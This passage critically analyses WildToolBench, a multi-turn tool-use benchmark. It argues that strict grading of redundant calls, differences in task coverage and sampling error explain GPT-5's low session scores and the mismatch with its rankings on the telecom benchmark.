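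Yu and colleagues attribute WildToolBench's difficulty to combined requests, omitted information and changes of task type. The last two can't explain why GPT-5 failed 38% of first tasks, which have no earlier turn to rely on and no previous task to switch from. Even if GPT-5 had kept its first-task accuracy of 62.11% throughout the session, the product of its task accuracies would be 14.9%, still below the 15% line.

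Strict grading probably explains a good deal more. A harmless extra lookup is enough to fail a WildToolBench task, whereas in telecom a model can try one repair and, if that fails, try another. The stricter rule hurts GPT-5 more than most models, because 31.67% of its errors (165 of 521 failed tasks) are "redundant calls", the largest share among the 16 models in the main results.

The next table shows what would happen if every failure with this label counted as a pass:

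| Model | Published task accuracy | With redundant-call failures as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| o1 | 58.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 65.2% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 48.7% | 51.0% |

GPT-5 would gain 16 points and overtake both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. That gain is an upper limit, because some extra calls do harm, such as a second booking, and a model allowed to continue after the extra call might have made another mistake later. Still, one grading rule can evidently change the order of these models. Even with this correction, GPT-5 would complete only 65.2% of the tasks, which would give a session accuracy of 18% over four tasks.

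The remaining difference probably comes from what the two benchmarks require, plus any errors in the answer key. Telecom covers one kind of customer problem, built from a limited set of faults. WildToolBench has 618 tools and covers many subjects. Half of its tasks require the model to ask a question or make several calls, and GPT-5 scored 32% and 34% on those two types. A model could therefore improve greatly on Telecom without improving much on WildToolBench.

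The rankings of the ten models disagree too. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, is about −0.3, or about zero without GPT-5. Sampling error weakens this as evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities. The other nine models' WildToolBench scores lie between 9.0% and 14.1% (23 to 36 sessions), so much of their order could be due to chance, and a chance order is unlikely to match another ranking even if both benchmarks measure the same abilities. Task accuracies have smaller margins of error and would give a fairer comparison.

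The published WildToolBench results cover models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show whether later models that improved on telecom also improved on mixed conversations. Running GPT-5.5 on the same sessions would test this directly. The tester should report task accuracy by type as well as session accuracy, and have someone check which redundant calls were harmless. If GPT-5.5 still failed half of the tasks because of real errors, Yu and colleagues would have a much stronger case that high scores on older benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model handles conversations like theirs. If it passed most of them, the progress on telecom would look more general than they suggest.
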